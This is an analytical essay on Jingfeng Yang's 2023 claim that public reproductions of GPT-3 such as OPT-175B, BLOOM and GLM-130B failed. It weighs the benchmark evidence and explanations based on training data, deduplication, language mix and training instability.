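# Why public reproductions of GPT-3 failed: Jingfeng Yang's 2023 essay and Yao Fu's earlier account

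## The essay, its author and whether the reproductions failed

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI sold access to it but kept the model itself private, and in 2022 several groups outside the company built models of about the same size that other researchers could obtain and study. Jingfeng Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, argued that all of them fell short of GPT-3. Yang dated the essay February 12, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, and wrote it partly for people who wanted to build their own GPT-3 or ChatGPT. In the first half, Yang looks for causes in the training data and in how the developers ran the training. In the second half, Yang gives practical advice on when to use OpenAI's newer GPT-3.5 models and when a smaller model trained for the job will do better.

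Yang was an applied scientist at Amazon, according to Yang's slides *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, which make the same argument as the essay point by point. Yao Fu, then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote a different essay with Hao Peng and Tushar Khot at the Allen Institute for AI. That essay, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the abilities of GPT-3.5 to their origins"; Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), asks how OpenAI got from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The English text was finished on December 11, 2022, and the Chinese one a week later, and Yang's essay lists the work among its references. *ChatGPT的使用、原理、用于科学的思考* (Zhengde Zhang, 2023), a Chinese talk on ChatGPT and its uses in science, went through Yang's causes in the month Yang's essay appeared, without naming an author for them. It also garbled the claim by listing GPT-3 itself and HELM, a set of tests, among the failed reproductions.

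Models of this kind learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, or weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it, examine it and train it further.

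OpenAI pretrained the original GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its most striking ability was in-context learning. It could often do a task it had no special training for if the prompt included a few worked examples. Researchers call this few-shot use, or one-shot or zero-shot use when the prompt contains one example or none.

The name "GPT-3" refers to more than one model, and much of the disagreement comes from that. OpenAI's API, its paid interface for programmers, offered the 2020 model as "davinci". In 2022 the API added code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had further training on code and instructions. People usually group these later models together as GPT-3.5. Yang warns readers that "GPT-3" in the essay mostly means these later models, but sometimes means the model of the 2020 paper.

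| Model | Date | Maker | Parameters | Access in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (original, "davinci") | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Paid API, no weights |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | Closed |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 175 billion | Weights for researchers, on request |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | BigScience, an international research collaboration | 176 billion | Weights open to download |
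| GLM-130B | July 2022 | Tsinghua University, with the start-up Zhipu.AI | 130 billion | Weights open to download |

### What Yang means by failure

Yang defined failure as "not matching the performance reported in the original GPT-3 paper" with a model of similar or larger size. By that definition, only GPT-3 and PaLM succeeded, and neither was public. Yang called public models such as OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B failures "to some extent", which is milder than the essay's title. Yang also thought the public community could probably reproduce GPT-3 eventually if it could try many different settings, and that the obstacle was the computing time each try required, at least two months on about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

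PaLM is the only informative case on the list of successes, because GPT-3 is itself the standard. PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so its better results are weak evidence about what a same-sized copy needed to get right. But size alone probably doesn't explain PaLM's lead, and here Yang has some unexpected support. In *OPT*, the paper in which Meta's team presented its model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found that PaLM generally did better than other models even after allowing for the number of parameters. They guessed that the quality and diversity of its training data were responsible.

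The OPT and GLM-130B papers reported results level with GPT-3 or better. Yang accepts this for some tasks but doubts that it would hold across everything the 2020 paper had tested. This is Yang's best argument, and it is reasonable because OPT's main comparison covered 16 tasks, most of them multiple-choice or close to it, while OpenAI had also tested GPT-3 on translation, arithmetic and trivia questions without reference material. A model can match another on commonsense multiple choice and still know fewer facts or translate worse. Yang adds that most users found OpenAI's models much better on a wide range of tasks. Fu and colleagues heard the same complaint, that OPT was "just bad", but they note that the testers were comparing it with text-davinci-002.

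### Fu's reading: a fair copy of a weak original

Fu and colleagues say people were disappointed in OPT because they had forgotten what the original GPT-3 was like. The 2020 model answered some queries sensibly and did passably on many benchmarks, but it did worse than far smaller models, such as Google's T5, on many tasks. It was hard to call it smart by the standards of December 2022. Someone who tried OPT after text-davinci-002 was therefore using a model roughly comparable to the original GPT-3. Citing the OPT paper and Stanford's HELM evaluation, they conclude that OPT "might be a good enough open-source approximation to the initial GPT-3".

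What had changed in the meantime, they argue, was everything OpenAI did after 2020. They reconstruct the sequence from OpenAI's papers and documentation:

- OpenAI produced code-davinci-002 by training on both text and code, probably followed by some tuning on instructions.
- Supervised instruction tuning turned that model into text-davinci-002.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the responses people prefer, then gave text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

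They say with some confidence that the ability to follow instructions comes from the tuning. They only lean towards the hypothesis that multi-step reasoning comes from the code, because all their evidence for it is correlational. More broadly, they think instruction tuning draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, because the tuning data is so small by comparison. OpenAI reported about 77,000 instructions.

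Fu and colleagues reasoned that if the abilities of GPT-3.5 lay dormant in the original GPT-3, they should lie dormant in OPT too, and outsiders could bring them out by tuning OPT on code and instructions. If OpenAI had instead started from a different base model, tuning OPT might not work. They thought the second possibility more likely, because the data for code-davinci-002 ran to 2021, while GPT-3's stopped in 2019, and the newer model could take in 8,192 tokens at once, compared with GPT-3's 2,048. That limit is hard to extend after training in a model with GPT-3's design.

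### Evidence about the wrong GPT-3

Yang's definition refers to the scores in the 2020 paper, but part of the evidence concerns "recent" results from OpenAI's API, which in February 2023 meant GPT-3.5. Even if OPT was far worse than text-davinci-003, that would reveal very little about whether it matched the original davinci.

HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, illustrates the difficulty, since both essays cite it but reach opposite conclusions. A Stanford team tested 30 models from 12 providers on the same 16 core scenarios, using the same few-shot method. This made the models much easier to compare, because earlier work had covered only 17.9% of those scenarios for these models, while HELM covered 96%. *Language Models are Changing AI*, by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, summarises the results and reports that the open models, including OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, did worse than the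 closed ones.

The closed models they name are text-davinci-002 (labelled "InstructGPT davinci v2"), Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, and TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The first two were tuned with human feedback, and the third is three times the size of OPT. They do not name davinci, the only model that could settle whether OPT reproduced the original GPT-3. Bommasani and colleagues also report that this kind of tuning let Anthropic's model compete with TNLG v2, which is ten times as large. An effect of that size could explain a wide gap between OPT and text-davinci-002 even if Meta's pretraining had gone perfectly. Yang compares OPT with OpenAI's latest models and Fu compares it with davinci, so both can be right about HELM, though only Fu's comparison is relevant to Yang's definition.

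Yang anticipated this objection. Others had already applied instruction tuning to the public models, producing OPT-IML from OPT and BLOOMZ from BLOOM. Both were still much worse than InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned line, and Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM. If instruction tuning were the whole difference, OPT-IML and BLOOMZ should have closed most of the gap.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that tuning of any kind would have made OPT as good as GPT-3.5. As evidence that OPT was a worse base model than the original GPT-3, it has three weaknesses:

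- **The tuning differed.** OpenAI used instructions and answers written by people, along with model outputs that people had picked out. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the details were not public, so nobody outside could give OPT the same treatment. Flan-PaLM's tuning was closer in kind to OPT-IML's, but there the base model is three times as large.
- **The base model probably differed.** If Fu and colleagues are right that code-davinci-002 did not grow out of davinci, the comparison sets a tuned OPT against a tuned successor to GPT-3.
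- **OPT-IML was only half of Fu's recipe.** Fu and colleagues proposed code and instructions together, and instruction tuning supplies just the instructions.

A fairer comparison for OPT-IML would have been text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model from before the large addition of code to the training data. Fu and colleagues describe it as worse than the later models in many respects and very poor at step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's early tuning had also left its model well short of GPT-3.5, so a tuned OPT that fell equally short would be performing much as a faithful copy of GPT-3 should.

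### Base model against base model

The most direct evidence on OPT comes from Meta's own tests. Zhang and colleagues set out to "roughly match" GPT-3, copied most of its design and settings, and described OPT-175B as "comparable to GPT-3". They tested it on 16 tasks from the 2020 paper, using OpenAI's prompts, and compared its scores with GPT-3's published ones.

Without examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. The paper says OPT trailed on three but names only two, ARC Challenge (hard school science questions) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). Three more tasks gave erratic results for both families of models; the smallest has 56 examples, so one answer moves the score by almost two points. On the last task, a word-meaning test called WIC, OPT was always ahead. OPT probably trailed on two tasks rather than three, since the groups would otherwise add up to 17 tasks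 instead of 16.

One of the two losses, on MultiRC, is also doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's davinci on that task in their own set-up, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. By Yang's definition, GPT-3 itself would have failed on it. Zhang's team were just as suspicious of GPT-3's published figures on WIC, where OPT won, and left both tasks out of their averages. Over the remaining 14 tasks, OPT's zero-shot average tracked GPT-3's. This leaves ARC Challenge as the only zero-shot task on which OPT clearly lost.

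The few-shot results are less favourable, and the paper is inconsistent about them. The main text describes OPT's average as similar to GPT-3's, but the caption to the chart of the same averages describes OPT as lagging behind with one example and with several. In-context learning was the real subject of the 2020 paper, as Fu and colleagues observe, so a shortfall here matters more than one on any single test. Under a strict reading of Yang's definition, this shortfall alone could make OPT a failure. The failure would be narrow, however, and differences in test procedure might also produce such a gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their procedure differed from OpenAI's.

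Zhang and colleagues also ran davinci through the API on tests that the 2020 paper had not included. OPT recognised hate speech better than davinci in every setting. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.667 against davinci's 0.628 without examples, and 0.759 against 0.354 with several examples and a yes-or-no answer. On a test of social stereotypes, OPT showed slightly more bias, scoring 69.5 against 67.2. They suspect that unmoderated social media text in OPT's training data contributed to both results, and that safety controls on the API may have lowered davinci's hate speech scores. Neither test counts towards Yang's definition, but the results make it hard to describe OPT as simply a weaker davinci.

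GLM-130B is harder to reconcile with the word "all" in Yang's title. The Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua KEG), which developed the model, reported in July 2022 that it scored 44.8% on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, which was 0.9 points above GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it reached 80.2%, against 76.2% for GPT-3 and 77.9% for PaLM. It achieved these scores with three-quarters of GPT-3's parameters, and half of the 400 billion tokens it was trained on were in Chinese.

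GLM-130B is not strictly comparable to davinci and OPT, which are pure base models, because about 5% of its pretraining consisted of instruction data from 70 datasets. The rest consisted of filling in blanks in text, which is close to the LAMBADA task. Two English tests are also a small sample, which was Yang's complaint. Still, GLM-130B, a smaller public model, had equalled GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, seven months before the essay appeared, and Yang names no task on which it did worse.

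In the same announcement, Tsinghua KEG put GLM-130B's lead on LAMBADA at 5.0% over davinci, 6.5% over OPT-175B and 13.0% over BLOOM-176B. If these are percentage points, OPT is about 1.5 points behind davinci and BLOOM about 8 points behind. The numbers are approximate (the group's own scores for GLM-130B and GPT-3 differ by 4.0 points, not 5.0), and the group labelled them intermediate. But the gap between OPT and BLOOM is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were considerably off. BLOOM's makers aimed at many languages, and Yang credits it with better results on some multilingual tasks and on translation, so an English test shows it at its worst, though most of the 2020 scores also measured performance in English.

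On this evidence, "failed" is too strong a word for OPT, which came close to the original GPT-3 on most of what Meta tested and probably trailed it somewhat in few-shot use. The word seems fair for BLOOM in English, though there are far fewer published comparisons to go on. Fu and colleagues address the causes only in a short list of questions at the end of their essay, where they ask why OPT and BLOOM are not so strong. They suggest that OPT's training process was too unstable, which is hard to reconcile with their view that OPT was a good enough copy in the first place. They say they do not know the reason for BLOOM, which fell further short, and ask readers with ideas to contact them.

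## Training data as the explanation

Yang first looks for causes in the training data. Yang argues that a classifier removed low-quality web pages from the data for GPT-3 and PaLM, and that this data had fewer duplicates and more varied text. GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM all drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw Common Crawl is full of spam, menus and copied text, so developers have to decide what to remove. The developers' papers support only part of Yang's account.

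| Model | Main sources | Screening of web text | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl (60% of training), pages linked from Reddit (22%), books (16%), Wikipedia (3%) | Quality classifier | Near-duplicate documents |
| PaLM | Social media conversations, web pages, books, code | Quality classifier | Duplicate documents |
| OPT | Part of the Pile (a public collection), Reddit, news, stories | Classifier on the Pile's Common Crawl portion only | Nearly identical documents |
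| BLOOM | Sources chosen by participants (62%), web crawl (38%) | Rules, with cut-offs set by native speakers | Near-duplicates and long repeated passages in the web crawl |

### Quality classifiers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes OpenAI's filter. OpenAI trained a simple statistical classifier, using Wikipedia, books and WebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to) as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as bad ones. The classifier gave every Common Crawl page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page if a random draw came out above 1 − *s*. With OpenAI's settings, the chance of keeping a page was 1/(2 − *s*)⁹. A page that scored 1 was always kept, one that scored 0.9 was kept 42% of the time, and one that scored 0 had about one chance in 500. The random draw let in a few pages unlike the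 good examples.

OpenAI also sampled its better sources more often. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of those used in training. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and the enlarged WebText 2.9 times, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

PaLM's developers built a similar classifier, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey. Yang says OPT and BLOOM had no such step, but this is partly wrong for OPT. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) say they followed OpenAI's method to prepare the Common Crawl portion of their collection, and Meta used that portion. However, they chose a looser setting to get enough text, keeping 24% of pages where OpenAI's setting would have kept 6%. Their classifier's only examples of good text were pages linked from Reddit. Going by the published sizes, the Common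 Crawl portion made up at most about 30% of OPT's data.

The larger difference between GPT-3 and OPT is probably how their training data was weighted. Books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit made up about 40% of the text GPT-3 was trained on. The nearest equivalents make up roughly 12% of OPT's data by size. Books alone make up about 2%, compared with 16% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues describe their corpus as a concatenation of datasets and don't mention giving the better ones extra weight. Yang's point about quality is therefore stronger as a claim about how much good text OPT was trained on than as a claim about a missing classifier.

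Yang is right that BLOOM had no classifier of this kind, because BigScience had decided against one. *BLOOM* (2022) objects to defining quality as whatever raises test scores, partly because treating Reddit links as a sign of quality had given earlier models a US-centred outlook. BigScience aimed for text "written by humans for humans", whatever its content. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules used to select such text. For example, BigScience dropped pages with too much repetition, too many special characters or too few common function words. These rules removed 17.2% of English web documents, making them far milder than OpenAI's filter.

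How much does a classifier help? *DataComp-LM* (2024) gives the most useful answer, because its experiments kept the model and training method fixed and changed only the data. One of them compared classifiers that had learned from different examples of good text. Each selected the top tenth of web pages, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. They averaged the results over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores zero:

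- 41.0 with instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations
- 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's good examples
- 34.7 with only pages linked from Reddit, the choice Gao and colleagues had made for the Pile

The 2.8-point gap between the last two is the closest thing to an estimate of how much OPT lost by using the Pile's classifier instead of GPT-3's. It is a rough guide because the test used much smaller models and a web-only corpus, and less than a third of OPT's data had been through the classifier.

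*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a similar benefit from selecting pages for educational value. Scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the school science test. ARC Challenge was one of the few zero-shot tasks on which OPT trailed GPT-3, so more books and reference text might have helped OPT there, though nobody has tested that at OPT's size. *GneissWeb* (2025) combined the best DataComp-LM classifier with a second one and other filters, and gained an average of 2.73 points over FineWeb across 11 benchmarks.

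A developer can train a good model without a quality classifier. Penedo et al. (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, deliberately avoided quality classifiers and cleaned Common Crawl with only rules and strict deduplication, yet their models beat models trained on the Pile. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) notes that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its Common Crawl text without publishing a detailed analysis of the effect, and finds that very aggressive filtering with a classifier can make a model worse on many tasks. The classifier's score only approximates quality, so filtering more strictly on it eventually stops helping.

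Doubts about classifier filtering have continued even as it has become standard. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025) reports that it improves test scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting the high-quality text the classifier learned from. Classifiers may also reward an encyclopedic style rather than useful content, a concern raised in the title of *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). A good classifier probably does raise benchmark scores, which Yang uses to define failure. But RefinedWeb makes it hard to argue that lacking one was enough to make BLOOM fail.

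### Near-duplicates

Two copies of a web page often differ slightly, so developers need a way to find documents that nearly match. They usually start by breaking each document into short phrases. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct phrases they share, divided by the number of distinct phrases that appear in either one.

Suppose two sites publish the same news agency report, and each version contains 100 different phrases. If they share 98 of these, there are 102 different phrases in total, so the similarity is 98/102, or about 0.96. Zhang and colleagues removed documents at 0.95 or above, so OPT would have been trained on only one version. If one site had rewritten the opening and the versions shared just 90 phrases, the similarity would be 90/110, or about 0.82, and both would have stayed in the training data.

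Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection would take far too long, several hundred thousand years for theirs by Gao and colleagues' estimate. MinHash avoids this by giving each document a short fingerprint. A random function turns every phrase into a number, and the method keeps the lowest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with other functions produces a list of numbers for each document. The software compares only documents whose lists match in some stretch, so it misses some pairs. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 92.5% chance of catching two documents with a similarity of 0.9.

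OpenAI deduplicated GPT-3's data with MinHash, which shrank it by about 10% on average. Gao and colleagues used MinHash on two parts of the Pile with a much lower similarity threshold, about 0.5, and found that 26% of the Common Crawl documents and 28% of those linked from Reddit were duplicates. They didn't have enough memory to search the whole Pile at once, so duplicates could remain across its parts.

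Zhang and colleagues searched for duplicates across all their datasets and remarked that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents". Yang takes this to mean that many duplicates remained in OPT's data afterwards. The remark reads more naturally as a description of the Pile before deduplication, since they go on to advise other users to clean it. Yang may still be right that duplicates remained, because a similarity threshold of 0.95 leaves looser copies in place.

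Many of the Pile's duplicates were deliberate. Gao and colleagues included three copies of Wikipedia and two of several other sources so that a model would see the best text more often. These extra copies make up about a third of the collection. If Meta's team started from that version, their clean-up would have removed the deliberate copies along with the accidental ones. OPT may have been hurt more by losing repetition that was meant to help than by having too much repetition, though the OPT paper does not settle this.

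Yang does not claim that BLOOM's training data was poorly deduplicated. BigScience searched its web crawl for near-duplicate documents and long repeated passages, and found that 21.67% of the text was duplicated on average. But it removed only exact copies from the computer code, and Laurençon and colleagues later found that almost 32% of the code consisted of near-duplicates. Code is about a tenth of the corpus, so these duplicates could hardly explain weak English results.

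Yang adds that a recent paper had found deduplication less important for avoiding overfitting than people had thought. The best test of this came two months later and used the Pile. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the ordinary Pile and once on a deduplicated version, and found no clear benefit from deduplication. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated Pile had only about 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it roughly one and a half times. OPT similarly trained for 300 billion tokens on 180 billion tokens of text.

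In contrast to *Pythia*, Penedo and colleagues found that strict deduplication gave small but fairly steady gains on several public datasets, including the Pile. Their method also cut repeated passages out of documents, and their models were small and saw far fewer tokens. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

*The FineWeb Datasets* shows that deduplication can go too far. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots at once, and a model trained on the result was barely better than one trained without this step. In one snapshot from 2013, the process had removed more than 90% of the text, and a model trained on what remained did worse than one trained on what had been removed. Useful pages tend to appear in many crawls, so the pages without copies included a lot of junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked much better.

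Almost all developers still deduplicate their training data. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists MinHash deduplication among the steps used to prepare data for GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One good reason to deduplicate, apart from test scores, is that it makes models less likely to memorise their training text. But duplication is the weakest of Yang's data explanations for OPT's shortfall. OPT's developers removed duplicates, *Pythia* found little benefit from doing so on the same collection, and GPT-3 itself was trained on its best sources about three times over.

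### Diversity and the mixture

Yang uses "diversity" to mean a range of subjects, forms (such as prose, code and tables) and languages. Yang's complaint is mainly about BLOOM, saying that its ROOTS corpus had "too many academic datasets" and too little of the general web. The proportions partly support this. Common Crawl and pages linked from Reddit together supplied 82% of GPT-3's training text. BigScience took 38% of ROOTS from a general web crawl and most of the rest from 252 sources that participants had identified, including existing research datasets and archives of scientific papers. It also collected pages from several hundred websites that participants had chosen.

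By Yang's own definition, however, ROOTS was more diverse than GPT-3's data. It covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, while OpenAI did not deliberately collect code for GPT-3. But only 30% of the corpus by size was English, so BLOOM's 366 billion training tokens probably included about 110 billion English ones. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them English.

BigScience had evidence that training on many languages would weaken BLOOM's English. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao et al., 2022) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that one trained on 13 languages did clearly worse on English tasks than one trained only on English. This is closer to a causal test than anything available for OPT, because BLOOM's own developers ran it while planning the model. The models tested were more than 100 times smaller than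 BLOOM, and larger models may cope better with many languages. Even so, I expect the language mix to explain more of BLOOM's weakness in English than the academic sources in its training data do.

Yang credits OPT with better diversity, since it drew on the Pile, which was designed to be diverse. But Meta used only eight of the Pile's 22 parts, about 43% of it by size. Zhang and colleagues say they excluded parts that tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter test model or were "otherwise deemed unsuitable". Gradient spikes are sudden jumps in the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns. The excluded parts include GitHub, Stack Exchange, court opinions, biomedical papers and Books3, the Pile's largest collection of books.

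Gao and colleagues had expected a GPT-3-sized model trained on the whole Pile to do much better than GPT-3 on research, software and symbol manipulation. OPT was trained on only part of the Pile and lost most of that expected advantage. Most of the omissions don't easily explain why OPT would do worse than GPT-3, because OpenAI had not set out to collect code, court opinions or biomedical papers either. The omission of Books3 is the exception, since books were a substantial part of GPT-3's training data.

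Gao and colleagues found that filtering web text raised a model's score on a standard benchmark but made it worse on more varied text. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal 40 GB samples of the Pile, raw Common Crawl and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the Pile model scored 50.1%, the CC-100 model 49.7% and the raw Common Crawl model 43.8%. On held-out text from the Pile, where the Pile model had an obvious advantage, the CC-100 model did even worse than the raw Common Crawl model. Gao and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed too much variety.

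RefinedWeb is the main evidence against diversity as Yang describes it, because models trained only on well-cleaned web text beat those trained on the Pile's mixture of 22 sources on general English tasks. But this result fits Yang's narrower claim that BLOOM needed more of the general web. Web pages already cover many subjects, so a corpus can have few sources and still be varied.

Like ROOTS, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) relied mostly on chosen sources, in its case public domain and openly licensed ones. Its makers removed non-English and toxic text, rebalanced the sources and trained two fully open 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. Comma was competitive with Llama models of similar size and training budget, so relying on chosen sources does not necessarily ruin a model. The developers of Olmo 3 stayed closer to GPT-3's recipe in 2025, taking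 about three-quarters of their pretraining mix from Common Crawl and most of the rest from scientific papers, code and mathematics.

None of these experiments retrained OPT or BLOOM on different data, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They make it likely that better data would have improved both models, but they cannot show how much of either model's shortfall the data caused. For BLOOM, the small share of English text is a plausible main cause. For OPT, whose shortfall is small, the best candidate is the small share of books and other curated text.

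## Unstable or short training as the explanation

The other causes Yang gives concern how the developers ran the training. At each step of pretraining, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, the software measures the average error (the loss), and a program called an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Normally the loss falls fast at first and then slowly for weeks, but in a loss spike it jumps within a few steps. It may come back down on its own, or it may diverge, in which case the developers have to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run.

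Yang says the causes of spikes are unclear, and argues that some of the remedies used for OPT and BLOOM weakened the models.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one possible cause of loss spikes with a ball in a valley, where the ball's height is the loss. In the simplest version, each step multiplies the ball's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. If η is 0.95 and λ is 2.5, the multiplier is −1.375, so each step carries the ball across the bottom to a point 37.5% further away on the other side. The ball settles only where λ is below 2/η, which is about 2.1 here. Cutting the learning rate to 0.5 raises that limit to 4, so the ball settles in the same valley. The same source also shows a model with just two weights whose loss rises tenfold within two steps before the model comes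 to rest in a flatter part of the valley. Whether spikes in large models work this way is still an open problem.

### OPT's run

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs over about two months. Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of problems, which are easy to confuse because both led to restarts.

During the training of Meta's OPT-175B, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The team removed more than 100 machines from service. These restarts wasted time, but training resumed from the last checkpoint with the same settings, so they are unlikely to have weakened the model.

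Loss divergences were a different matter, because the team responded by changing the settings:

- They lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which let the run recover.
- Early on, they cut the gradient clipping threshold, a cap on the size of the correction computed at each step, from 1.0 to 0.3.
- They replaced the AdamW optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method. Progress soon stalled, and they switched back.
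- They moved to a newer version of Megatron, part of their training software, which eased the growth of the model's internal values.

OPT's planned peak learning rate was 0.00012, twice GPT-3's. The first cuts to that rate therefore brought OPT closer to the training setup it was meant to copy.

The OPT team had little room for careful experiments. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), an unofficial workshop record, summarises a talk by Susan Zhang, one of OPT's lead developers. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, and the training needed 33 days even if nothing went wrong. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, some of them affected by a bug in the code that split the model across chips. They settled most decisions by debate. Meta published the team's 114-page logbook, and *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes a warning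 from it that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

### Why restarting worked for PaLM

PaLM's training was also unstable, with roughly 20 loss spikes according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, Google's team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data. Yang contrasts PaLM with OPT because the PaLM team changed almost none of its settings during training.

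Yang thinks a method as simple as skipping batches worked partly because PaLM's training was bitwise deterministic. Google had fixed the order of the data in advance, so the same checkpoint and the same batches would always give exactly the same result. This makes it possible to find and remove the batches that precede a spike. But an exact replay would reproduce the spike, so skipping those batches must have prevented it.

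The skipped batches did not necessarily contain bad text. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led PaLM's training, told the same workshop that spikes seemed to go with particular batches, but *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, attributes them to interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer. A batch can therefore be harmless at one point in training and set off a spike at another.

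*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a version of the skipping method that dropped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from recent values and restored the optimizer's earlier state. More spikes followed, and the researchers concluded that skipping had only postponed the instability. This fits PaLM's record, since its spikes also kept coming back. Skipping was sufficient for PaLM because the model was stable enough to train for a long time between spikes.

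Yang credits that stability to several design choices. Google used a modified Adafactor optimizer, set the starting weights differently for different parts of the model, and left out bias terms (constants added inside each layer) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training). It also scaled down the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token, and added a small penalty, now known as z-loss, to keep them from drifting. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, from an open model-building project, offer some later support for the penalty. They conclude that z-loss mitigated exploding logits late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Yang doesn't separate the effects of these choices, and most of them are reasons to expect a smoother run rather than direct evidence of a better model.

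### Float16 and bfloat16

Yang also suspects the number format. Float16 and bfloat16 both store a number in 16 bits, but float16 uses 5 bits for the number's scale and 10 for its digits, while bfloat16 uses 8 and 7. Bfloat16 therefore covers a far wider range with less precision.

The largest number float16 can hold is 65,504, so a value of 70,000 overflows and becomes infinity, which can then spread through later calculations. Bfloat16 can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Near 70,000 it can only represent multiples of 512, so it stores the value as 70,144, an error of 0.2% that training can usually tolerate.

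Float16 also rounds very small numbers to zero. Zhang and colleagues used the standard remedy, dynamic loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the corrections, then divides the factor out again. If something overflows, the software lowers the factor. In OPT's run, divergences tended to coincide with this factor collapsing towards zero and the values in the model's last layer surging. The team chose restart points where the factor was still at least 1.

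At the workshop, Zhang called the failure to use bfloat16 an oversight. Using float16 instead probably did make the run harder, but it is a weak explanation for OPT falling short of GPT-3, because GPT-3 probably used float16 too. According to the 2020 paper, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, and Yang notes that float16 was the only 16-bit option on those. Tsinghua KEG also used float16 for GLM-130B, which matched GPT-3 on MMLU.

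### BLOOM's extra layer

BigScience began with trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model, using float16 on V100 chips. Some of these runs diverged beyond recovery. The team found that training became much more stable with an extra normalization layer, which rescales the numbers representing each token just after the model looks them up. It then got A100 chips and trained the final model in bfloat16, which solved the instability, but kept the extra layer. *BLOOM* says bfloat16 may have made the layer unnecessary.

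BigScience already knew that the layer had a cost. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, measured it on models with 1.3 billion parameters, using the average zero-shot score on 27 English tasks. Random guessing would score 33.3. The same tests covered two of BLOOM's other departures from GPT-3:

| Change | Score before | Score after | Difference |
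|---|---|---|---|
| Extra normalization layer | 43.46 | 42.24 | −1.22 |
| 13 languages instead of English only | 41.72 | 38.55 | −3.17 |
| ALiBi instead of learned position embeddings | 41.71 | 43.70 | +1.99 |

ALiBi is a way of encoding how far apart two tokens are. Yang mentions it only as a possible help with long texts, but in these tests it improved performance more than the normalization layer reduced it. The effects may not simply add up or carry over to BLOOM's size. If they hold even roughly, the layer was a small mistake that reduced performance well under half as much as the mix of languages did.

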